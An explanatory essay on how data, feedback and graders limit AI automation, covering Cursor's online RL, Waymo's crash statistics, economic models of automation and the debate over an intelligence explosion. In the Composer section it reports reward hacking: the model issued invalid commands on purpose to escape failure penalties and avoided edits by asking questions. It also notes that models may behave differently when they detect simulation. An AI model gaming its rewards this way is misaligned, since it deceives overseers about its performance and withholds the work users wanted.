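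DeepMind didn't have to pay for the archive. Scientists had worked out the structures for their own research, largely with public money, and journals came to require them to deposit the results. DeepMind could also use the archive to grade its predictions, by comparing each predicted shape with the measured one. AlphaFold therefore shows what compute can do once the data exist, but it is a poor guide to the cost of starting from nothing.

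A developer without such an archive could have its model propose experiments and learn from the results, but the rollouts would be expensive. Kourabi and Patel report that one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. With one $500 experiment per attempt, 64 attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $16 million for a single pass, compared with Mechanize's estimate of $240,000 for the compute. A laboratory with 100 robots, each finishing four experiments a day, would need 80 days to run all 32,000 experiments. The Protein Data Bank took about half a century to accumulate the data that AlphaFold used.

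## Observations of deployed systems that learn from use

AlphaFold's developers got their data from people who had collected it for other reasons. A company can get data in a similar way from its own customers, who produce it whenever they use its product. The loop that results is known as a *data flywheel*:

1. Customers use the product, and software records what it did and how they responded.
2. The developer turns the responses into training examples or rewards.
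3. It trains a new version, tests it and releases it.
4. If the new version is better, more people use it and produce more data.

A product can improve by learning from use only if its use reveals whether it succeeded, the developer has the right to train on the records, and more data would still make it better. A tool that drafts insurance settlements would meet the first condition only in part. When a claims handler accepts a draft, the developer learns that she agrees with it, but not whether the claimed damage, such as a burst pipe, really happened.

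### Rewards from the Tab key

The code editor Cursor comes close to meeting all three. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how these responses become a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

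0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the edit and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This kind of training needs responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can compute the next one. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, so a round covered roughly 25 to 33 million requests, although many requests produce no suggestion. Cursor could complete at least 12 rounds a day, compared with one every five years for the insurer waiting for the results of foundation repairs.

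The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned which suggestions to leave out. This is useful, because bad suggestions interrupt people, but it isn't evidence that the model could write code it couldn't write before.

A rejection is also a rough measure of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. If a user spends eleven seconds reading a good suggestion, the system trains the model as if the suggestion were bad. With millions of responses, random errors like this should largely cancel out, but the model may still learn to avoid suggestions that take a long time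 to read.

### When the user is the grader

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits whole files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that training on real use is worthwhile even in programming, where simulation works well, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. A Cursor researcher interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* adds that a model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently there.

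By March 2026, Cursor could release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In each round, it collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests that it has not got worse. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. A live comparison is good evidence that the new version caused these changes, but they are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is also an imperfect measure of its quality, because a security hole can go undiscovered for months.

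Composer also found ways to exploit the feedback. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor then counted these examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because real users complain. That is plausible for a coding tool whose users notice the missing edit, but less so for an insurance customer who does not know that the policy covered her claim.

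Larger improvements seem to have come from sources other than live feedback. On Cursor's own test, CursorBench, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state-of-the-art coding* attributes the gain to better pretraining and to RL on long coding tasks. For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits harder environments, text hints at the points where the model went wrong, and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Live feedback is not on that list of improvements. In one kind of synthetic task, an agent deletes a feature from working software and the model must rebuild it. Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it inherited most of its general knowledge.

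Usage data can also serve as ordinary training material. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI had trained together on a mixture that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers and agents work. Cursor has not published a comparison with the same model trained without that data, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench.

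### Who lets Cursor learn

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of users who turn on Privacy Mode, but it may use the code, prompts and editing actions of those who turn it off. The consultancy Equal Experts says in its guidance, *Cursor*, that business accounts have Privacy Mode on automatically, while people on free and Pro plans must switch it on themselves. The live feedback may therefore come disproportionately from individuals and small projects, and the model may learn less about the code of banks and insurers.

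A change of owner can make these permissions uncertain. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that a new code-hosting service was on by default for paying users and had no published data terms. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes concerns among the company's engineers in the weeks before an August product launch. An investigation does not establish that any data was misused, but worried customers can withhold their data, which would slow the improvements that depend on it.

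### Driving, where failures are rare

Driving gives slower feedback because crashes are rare, and a developer can't release an untested model every two hours to see how it performs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its software undergoes a formal safety review before deployment. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo put the total at 271.3 million by June 2026. The table compares the cars' crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

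| Driverless miles | Injury crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (to October 2023) | 85% fewer | |
| 56 million | | 85% fewer |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

The first row comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), the second from a peer-reviewed study reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the third from *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). Waymo analyzed the data for the latest results itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require.

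Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injury crashes has hardly changed while its mileage has grown 38-fold. The extra miles may still have improved its driving, because the company also moved into new cities and changed how it calculates the human rate, and both could affect the comparison. Better driving can also prevent only some of the crashes, since the figures count them regardless of fault. About half of those that caused injuries were front-to-rear collisions, probably including many in which another driver ran into the Waymo.

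The figure for serious injuries looks more like steady improvement, but it is now based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. At four million miles a week, the fleet has such a crash roughly once every five months. As the cars improve, they fail less often per mile, so Waymo has to learn mostly from near misses, minor collisions and simulation. The fleet has almost covered the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

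Waymo's experience in one city seems to carry over to others. In Atlanta, after fewer than nine million miles, it had 87% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, compared with 71% fewer in Phoenix after 92 million. Atlanta's reduction is larger because the human crash rate there is over three times as high. Waymo's own rate was higher in Atlanta, at 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, than in Phoenix, at 0.56. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

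Waymo still has to prepare for each new city. It maps the streets, drives them with trained staff on board, looks for local differences and then tests without staff before it admits the public. In Miami it began preparing in early 2025, removed the staff that November and opened to the public in January 2026. This took about a year, even though Waymo had already driven many millions of driverless miles elsewhere. Waymo can prepare several cities at once, so the preparation delays each city more than it limits the total number of cities.

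By the end of 2025, Tesla's customers had driven over six billion miles with its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, dozens of times Waymo's driverless total. Yet when Tesla launched robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in every car to intervene, and it began offering some rides without one only in January 2026. Mileage alone did not determine which company offered driverless rides first. The companies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of mileage. For example, Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar. Supervised miles are also less informative about failure, because when the owner takes the wheel, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed. The low crash rates that Tesla publishes for these cars can't be compared with Waymo's, because they measure the software and an attentive owner together.

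### When data protects the first company

If more use always made a product better, the first company into a market might be impossible to catch. In *Data-enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright examined this using a model of two firms that compete on price while their products improve with use. They distinguish learning *across* customers, in which each customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning *within* one customer, in which the product adapts to the person using it.

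With learning across customers, a simplified version of the model gives a product the value

s + f(N)

where s is its quality without any usage data, N is how much data the firm has gathered from all its customers, and f is the learning curve. The first firm's protection depends on the shape of f. Suppose that usage data can make a claims tool worth up to $30 more per claim, and compare a tool that learns quickly with one that learns slowly:

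| Claims processed | Value added, fast learning | Value added, slow learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $15.00 | $1.40 |
| 200,000 | $24.00 | $5.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $28.60 | $15.00 |
| 5,000,000 | $29.70 | $25.00 |

An entrant with 200,000 claims is $4.60 per claim behind a rival with a million if learning is fast, and $10 behind if it is slow. Once the rival has processed five million, the gaps are $5.70 and $20. If learning is fast, the entrant can offset the gap with a discount or a slightly better underlying model. An established firm is therefore safest when learning is slow and continues for a long time. A newcomer with much better technology can still win, as when GPT-4 outperformed Bloomberg's specialised finance model.

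Learning within one customer works more like a switching cost. An insurer whose tool has learned its payment rules loses that adaptation if it changes supplier. But a new customer starts from nothing with every supplier, so this kind of learning helps a firm keep its existing customers but not win new ones. Firms have a reason to offer new customers low prices, since they can recover the money later. Hagiu and Wright show that when both kinds of learning occur together, customers' expectations also matter, because a customer who will find it hard to leave wants the product that many others will help to improve.

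Cursor's feedback mostly produces learning across customers, which offers limited protection against rivals that have users of their own. Jackson and colleagues say the company is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would add learning within each customer. GitHub also uses RL and frequent model updates to improve Copilot's edit suggestions.

### Whether more data keeps helping

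Studies of older products have mostly found that the benefit of additional data shrinks. Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2019) examined Amazon's weekly sales forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*. Statistical theory suggested that errors would fall in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of weeks of sales history for each. Under this formula, halving the second term takes four times as much history. In Amazon's data, a longer history did improve forecasts, with diminishing returns, but having more products in a category made almost no difference. Forecasts also improved over time for reasons other than the amount of data, which Bajari and colleagues put down to better models and technology.

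Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2017) found little evidence that search results became less accurate after search engines shortened how long they kept users' past searches. But the study tested the loss of old records, which may be the least useful ones, and popular searches still produced plenty of new data every day.

Averages can also hide what happens to rare searches. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Tobias Klein and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of user data it could draw on. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. The overall difference in quality came from less popular searches. An engine handling five billion searches a day would collect 100 examples of a one-in-a-million query within half an hour, while an engine handling ten million a day would need ten days.

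Both findings can therefore be true. Most burst-pipe claims resemble thousands of earlier ones, so another million files would barely improve the average decision, but they might include the first hundred staged leaks. Whether this matters depends on how serious a mistake on a rare case is. Language models may have weakened the big search engines' advantage since these studies, because a model can often interpret a rare query using what it learned from text, without data on what earlier users clicked.

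### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that developers' spending on training environments is evidence that models can't learn on the job. People learn new software at work by making mistakes and being corrected, without having to practise every program beforehand. If models were about to learn this way, he reasoned, developers would have little reason to build practice environments for spreadsheets and web browsers. Without this ability, models would remain poor substitutes for employees, because every job includes small tasks specific to one workplace, and he doubted that anyone would build a training loop for each of them.

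Patel is right that models lack the ability to learn quickly on the job, but spending on preparing them for tasks in advance is weaker evidence of this than he suggests. Training a person produces one trained worker, while a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies, so preparing a model for a common task could pay even if it learned quickly on the job. The preparation is also getting cheaper. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and how to verify the solution, and groups of agents then built and tested the training environment. Patel's argument is strongest for tasks that too few people need done to recover the cost of preparation.

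David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, are more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that what AI learns from its own experience will eventually far exceed what it learns from human data. They expect agents to act continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world instead of people's opinions of an answer. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more.

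Unlike mathematics, however, a person's health has no exact checker. An assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might discourage them from seeing a doctor about an irregular heartbeat. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's feedback adjust which measurements count. Composer's clarifying questions show that user feedback can also have loopholes, but that a developer who is watching can close them.

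Systems in use in 2026 learn from experience in a more limited way than either side has in mind. Composer's weights change several times a day, but each change combines many people's responses, so one programmer's correction has almost no effect. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can save notes about a user or project and retrieve them later, but this works better for explicit rules than for a handler's judgment.

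The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle to copying Cursor's approach elsewhere. An insurer that handled 200,000 claims a year, with 100 suggestions accepted or rejected on each, would take 20 years to collect as many responses as Tab gets requests in a day. The insurer might need far fewer responses, since Cursor has had no reason to use less feedback, and insurers could also pool theirs.

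## Forecasting models with data and environments added

A forecaster can account for slow or scarce feedback by raising the estimate of compute required or by modeling data and graders separately. The best-known forecasts use the first method or leave feedback out.

### Models that rank tasks by compute

Ajeya Cotra converted slow feedback into compute in her 2020 draft report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. She introduced the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience a model needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. The unit is the subjective second, the amount of thinking a person would do in one second. In simplified form,

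training compute = F × H × N

where F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and N is the number of samples that training needs, which is larger for larger models.

A next-word prediction can be checked at once, so H is about a second. If a claims model had to work for an eight-hour day before its work could be judged, H would be 28,800 seconds and training would take 28,800 times as much compute. Growing 2.5-fold a year, compute would take about 11 years to increase that much. At 12-fold a year, it would take about four.

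This works for a model that is busy for the whole day, but not for one that spends time waiting. An insurer that stabilises a house and checks for cracks after five years uses hardly any compute in between, so the wait adds almost nothing to H, but more chips can't shorten it. The formula also assumes that the N samples are available. Long tasks may not need long horizons, since language models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do some tasks that take people hours.

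Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model machines taking over tasks in order of computational complexity, mainly to study the effect on wages. Wages collapse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit, because machines eventually do everything, but may rise forever if there is always a long enough tail of harder tasks. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also automates more tasks as effective compute grows, and adds investors who buy more chips when they expect automation to pay. Neither model has a separate stock of data that could run short in one industry but not another.

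Judging whether a foundation repair will last may take little computation, so a forecast that ranks tasks only by compute would predict that it will be automated early. However, it could be among the last tasks for which anyone has enough results to train a model.

### The later of two dates

The simplest repair is to give each task a second date. If compute reaches the task's threshold in year cᵢ, and its data and grader are ready in year dᵢ, AI can take over the task in year

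tᵢ = max(cᵢ, dᵢ)

The table applies this to three insurance tasks, with invented figures.

| Task | Compute needed, relative to today | Data and grader ready in | Automated in, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Automated in, if compute grows 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting customers' letters | 10 times | 1 year | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Settling burst-pipe claims | 100 times | 3 years | 5 years | 3 years |
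| Judging foundation repairs | 1,000 times | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |

Compute determines the dates for the first two tasks when it grows slowly, so a forecaster who ignored data would get both right, but data determines all three dates when compute grows fast. Data therefore matters most in forecasts that assume the fastest growth in compute, and those forecasts most often leave data out.

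Uncertainty about when compute and data will be ready adds a further delay. Suppose compute will be ready in either two years or six, with equal probability, and the same is true of the data. Each takes four years on average, but automation requires both. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one takes six years is 75%, so automation is five years away on average. The delay would be smaller if AI helped to prepare the data, because fast progress in compute would then bring both dates forward.

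### Domains worth preparing

Some tasks will stay with people because preparing them costs more than it would save. A developer has reason to prepare a domain if

p × b × n × A > F

where p is the chance that training works, b is the yearly saving per worker that the developer can keep, n is the number of workers, and F is the cost of preparation and training. A converts a yearly sum into its present value, and is about 3.8 for five years of savings at a discount rate of 10%.

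The earlier cost estimate for home insurance claims was $2 million. If AI saves $12,000 per worker and the developer keeps a tenth of that, the domain needs at least 440 workers to justify the cost when training is certain to work, and 880 when the chance of success is only 50%. If the cost halved every year, the minimum of 440 would fall to 55 within three years, so AI would reach smaller domains without any change in what it can learn.

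Fast progress in general models makes preparation cheaper, but it also shortens how long a prepared model can earn money. GPT-4, which outperformed BloombergGPT on several financial tests, was already out when Bloomberg published its paper. A developer who expects next year's general model to handle the domain without preparation can count on only one year of savings, which raises the minimum to over 1,800 workers. That developer may do better to wait. If every developer waits, the domain stays unprepared until general models can handle it.

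### Compute as a substitute for data

The first repair treats compute and data as separate requirements, when a developer can often make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Economists usually describe this with a formula in which capability is

[aCʳ + (1 − a)Dʳ]^(1/r)

where C is compute, D is data, a is the weight on compute, and r determines how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), and a higher elasticity means easier replacement. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, r is zero and the formula becomes CᵃD¹⁻ᵃ.) The table sets a at 0.5 and starts with one unit each of compute and data, which give a capability of 1. The last two columns turn the question round and show the threshold θ for a task that needs a capability of 3.

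| Elasticity | Capability with 10 units of compute | With 100 units | With 10,000 units | Compute needed for a capability of 3 | The same, with twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | No amount is enough | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 100 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 2,550 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, capability cannot exceed 2 unless the developer finds more data, however much compute it uses. Doubling the data turns an impossible task into one that needs six units of compute. At an elasticity of 1 or more, a finite amount of compute is always enough, so missing data only raises the amount needed. People who claim that missing data makes a task impossible and people who claim that it only increases the compute needed could therefore agree on everything except the elasticity.

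There is some evidence on it for ordinary text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to language models in 2022 in which the avoidable part of a model's error is roughly proportional to

1/Nᵅ + 1/Dᵝ

where N is the size of the model and D the amount of text. However large the model, the error stays above the second term. If both exponents were 0.3, which is close to the original estimates, the elasticity between size and text would be 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

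That is a poor guide to claim files, though. A developer can also spend compute on rollouts and synthetic claims, and a larger general model brings knowledge from other fields, as GPT-4 did in finance. The elasticity could be above 1 for burst-pipe claims and below 1 for an insurer's unwritten habits. It may also fall as compute grows, once a model has learned whatever other data can teach it about the domain. Estimating it would require training progressively larger models on the same files, and nobody seems to have done that for a whole occupation.

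### 19,000 tasks at $800,000 each

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists roughly 19,000 tasks. If each needed its own training tasks and software copy, at the $800,000 in the middle column of the earlier budget, the total would be

19,000 × $800,000 = $15.2 billion

Adding training compute, at $2,400 per training task, raises the total to $38 billion. Large AI developers could afford either amount. The total without that compute is less than the $19 billion OpenAI is projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

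Time is more of a constraint. If vendors can prepare 1,000 occupational tasks a year, they need 19 years to prepare all 19,000. If they start at that rate and double their capacity annually, they need about 4.3 years. Starting at 500 a year instead adds only about one year, so the growth rate matters far more than today's capacity.

The number of expert hours needed gives a rough check on whether this is realistic. If each item on the list needs 500 training tasks at seven hours each, the whole list takes about 66 million hours. Mercor's payments in the summer of 2026 were enough for about 42,000 hours a day, and at that rate Mercor alone could supply the hours in a little over four years. Finding people who can check the experts' work may be harder.

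The total is only illustrative because O*NET's tasks vary greatly. Some are too small to need a separate domain, while diagnosing patients would require many. A large share are physical and would need robots, for which $800,000 is probably far too low.

Transfer would shrink the total. Suppose the tasks fall into 1,900 groups of ten, and that preparing one task saves a share s of the cost of each of the other nine. The total becomes

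1,900 × $800,000 × [1 + 9(1 − s)]

| Share saved, s | Total cost | Time at 1,000 full preparations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15.2 billion | 19 years |
| 8% | $14.1 billion | 17.6 years |
| 50% | $8.4 billion | 10.5 years |
| 90% | $2.9 billion | 3.6 years |

Eight per cent is about the average transfer that Xi and colleagues measured between very different environments, although they measured transfer as a share of the improvement, not of the cost. Tasks that use the same software should be nearer the bottom of the table.

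The list may also grow while vendors work through it. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models an economy in which automation and research create new tasks, such as prompt engineering. If the list grew by 5% a year, 950 new tasks would appear in the first year and more each year after that, so vendors preparing 1,000 a year would never finish. If their capacity doubled every year, they would still finish in about four and a half years.

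Missing graders are a more serious problem for this kind of estimate. If nobody can build a reliable grader for a tenth of the tasks, the estimated cost falls to $13.7 billion because there is nothing to buy for those tasks, even though full automation never arrives. If those tasks take up a tenth of working time and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, output per worker can rise at most tenfold, even if AI does everything else at no cost. Slow graders can also delay full automation. A domain that needs eight rounds of feedback, with each round taking five years, takes 40 years to automate, even if the other 18,999 domains take four years.

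### Data as a by-product of work

In the sum above, developers have to buy all their data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume instead that every task generates data as people or machines do it. AI's productivity in a task is

f × D^η

where D is the data that bears on the task, f is how much AI can learn from it, and η lies between 0 and 1, so that each extra record helps less than the last. Firms use AI for a task once it is cheaper than labour. In a footnote, Farboodi and colleagues also allow for a cold start by subtracting a constant k from AI's productivity, so that AI can't do the task at all until the data reaches (k/f)^(1/η). This is the counterpart of θᵢ, a threshold in data instead of compute. With η at 0.2, the value in their simulations, doubling k/f raises the data threshold 32-fold.

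The model's main prediction is a long tail. While the stock of machines stays fixed and tasks are not too easy to substitute for each other, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1 − η))

where t is time. With η at 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so halving the share takes 16 times as long. If people still did 10% of tasks after five years on this path, they would do 5% after 80. AI could do many of these tasks, but it has so little data on them that labour stays cheaper.

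Letting data from one task help with others makes full automation more certain in the long run. In the simulations, it gives automation a one-time boost but does not change its eventual pace. It can also hold some sectors back, because if data circulates mainly within a core of tasks such as software, machines become so productive there that firms have less reason to use them elsewhere.

When firms can also build more machines, output instead grows without limit in a finite time, because data makes machines more valuable and extra machines produce more data. The slow tail therefore depends on assuming a fixed stock of computers and robots, which is reasonable over a few years but not over 80. The model gives no estimated dates. It also keeps η fixed, which rules out the invention of ways to learn more from less data.

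### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Such an invention might come from AI itself. If AI systems could do AI research, they might improve the software that trains their successors, which would then improve it faster still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when a loop like this keeps accelerating without any growth in human researchers or compute. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

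- how much software progress each increase in research effort produces
- how much a gain in AI capability adds to research effort
- how much capability rises when the software improves

Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at about 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The loop sustains itself only if the product of the three factors exceeds 1, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported that a model from this period made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, which gives a product of around 0.6, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the return per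 point has been rising.

Data is an input to capability in their model, but they left it out of the calculation because they found hardly any public estimates of what laboratories spend on it. A data shortage would show up in the third quantity. If it halved the 6.5, each point would have to add about 31% to research effort. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at work that is easy to check, including improving its own algorithms, while its other abilities improve only as data becomes available. A forecaster who saw only the progress on easily checked work would expect the rest of the economy to follow much sooner than it would.

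### Forethought's case that data only slows the explosion

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 8 September 2026, gives the fullest argument that data will not prevent such an acceleration. It deals with a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI research speeds up while the amount of compute hardly changes, and divides the future into three stages.

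| Stage | What may be in short supply | Forethought's estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns to do AI research | Records and environments for research work | Could be a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Data better than human experts can provide, and examples of newly invented methods | Probably less than doubles the time |
| AI learns the economy's other jobs | Records of thousands of kinds of work | Most work in competitive industries within about a year |

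Forethought defines the start of the explosion as the point when a company's AIs working alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers working alone. Because the two have different strengths, together they might supply ten times the research labour of either alone. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and compute for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2), and AI overall about twice as fast.

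Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to hold back AI progress, because better software achieves the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. It takes two other problems more seriously. The first is that developers have so far improved their data mostly by drawing on what human experts already know. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. The second, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax, is that a new method invented by AI won't come with the millions of human-written posts and programs that taught today's models about current methods. A few papers won't replace that material for models that learn from 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person does.

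Forethought argues that both problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. The two problems would lengthen these steps to six months and one and a half months, so the second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the bottleneck lengthens each step by the same proportion. Later steps might be delayed more, because good examples could become harder to construct and check as AI moves further beyond human knowledge. In Forethought's example, the second step would have to take six times as long as planned before progress stopped accelerating, but this margin is large because the example assumes a fourfold acceleration to begin with. If the steps instead took four months and three months,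 a bottleneck that made the first 50% longer and doubled the second would leave both at six months. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the initial acceleration, and on their figures there is not yet any self-sustaining acceleration.

Forethought also accepts that much of what researchers count as progress in algorithms may be progress in data. That weakens its point about quantity, because past gains in efficiency might be hard to repeat without the people who supplied the data. It replies that data in many fields has been approaching the limit of human expertise for some time, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

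### From the data centre to the rest of the economy

For the last stage, Forethought relies on a distinction between a trained model and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning method produced expert players of both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. AI researchers could therefore develop a method that learns as efficiently as people do, testing it on digital tasks as different as accounting software and computer games, and then apply it to ordinary jobs. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience per job to learn from.

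Getting the records partly depends on bargaining. Forethought expects companies to sell their data for a high price, or to let a developer train a model that only they can use. But it says a sale could fail if companies hold out for more money. Suppose three companies in an industry earn $1 million each, and the industry would earn $9 million if all three shared their data but only $5 million if two did. An equal split of the $9 million gives each company $3 million. But the last company to hold out could demand $4 million of the $5 million, so each has a reason to hold out until last. Forethought expects competition to break such deadlocks, since firms without AI would struggle against a rival that had it.

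Four months earlier, Tom Reed made the opposing case in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), which argues that for most tasks the necessary data does not exist yet, so more efficient learning won't help. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate or raise money for a company, but almost no record of the steps people took and how each turned out. Reed compares learning from such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Some of the missing information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product. He also doubts that AI researchers could pick the best learning method without testing the options on a wide range of real problems.

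Reed claims that D is zero in the substitution formula. If the elasticity is 1 or less, capability is then also zero, however much compute is used. Forethought also proposes to collect some data from the world, quickly, once the learning method is ready, so the two positions differ mainly over how much data AI must collect and how long that takes.

Davidson, who now works at Forethought, and Reed both made their cases to the news site Transformer before the September paper came out. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the recording would take months, the first attempt to use it would fail, and such delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, said that scaling up too fast would just produce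 "slop". According to Transformer, both sides expect the transformation to happen but disagree about when. One side expects it to begin within months of AI automating its own research, and the other expects that to take perhaps five years, 20 or more.

Few replies to the September paper have been published. One reader of Forethought's newsletter agrees that learning methods generalise better than trained models, but suspects that an explosion can't begin until AI learns from data about as efficiently as people do. The reader argues that good researchers keep updating their sense of which ideas are promising, and that a quickly changing field gives them few examples to learn from. If so, the efficient learning method that Forethought expects the explosion to produce would have to come before it. A commenter on an Epoch AI post expects that by the time AI can do AI research, developers will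 have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work. The commenter sees the scale of that effort as a reason not to expect software alone to produce an explosion.

The thousand cameras are the weakest part of Forethought's plan. Meta had trouble recording its own staff for even a few months, and camera footage does not show why a claims handler distrusts an invoice. An AI with a better learning method might infer the reason from fewer clues, as a good apprentice does. But 300 years of experience collected over four months would include no results that take longer than four months to appear. That is mostly long enough for burst pipes, but for foundation repairs, AI would have to learn from the insurer's old files or wait to see whether cracks appear.
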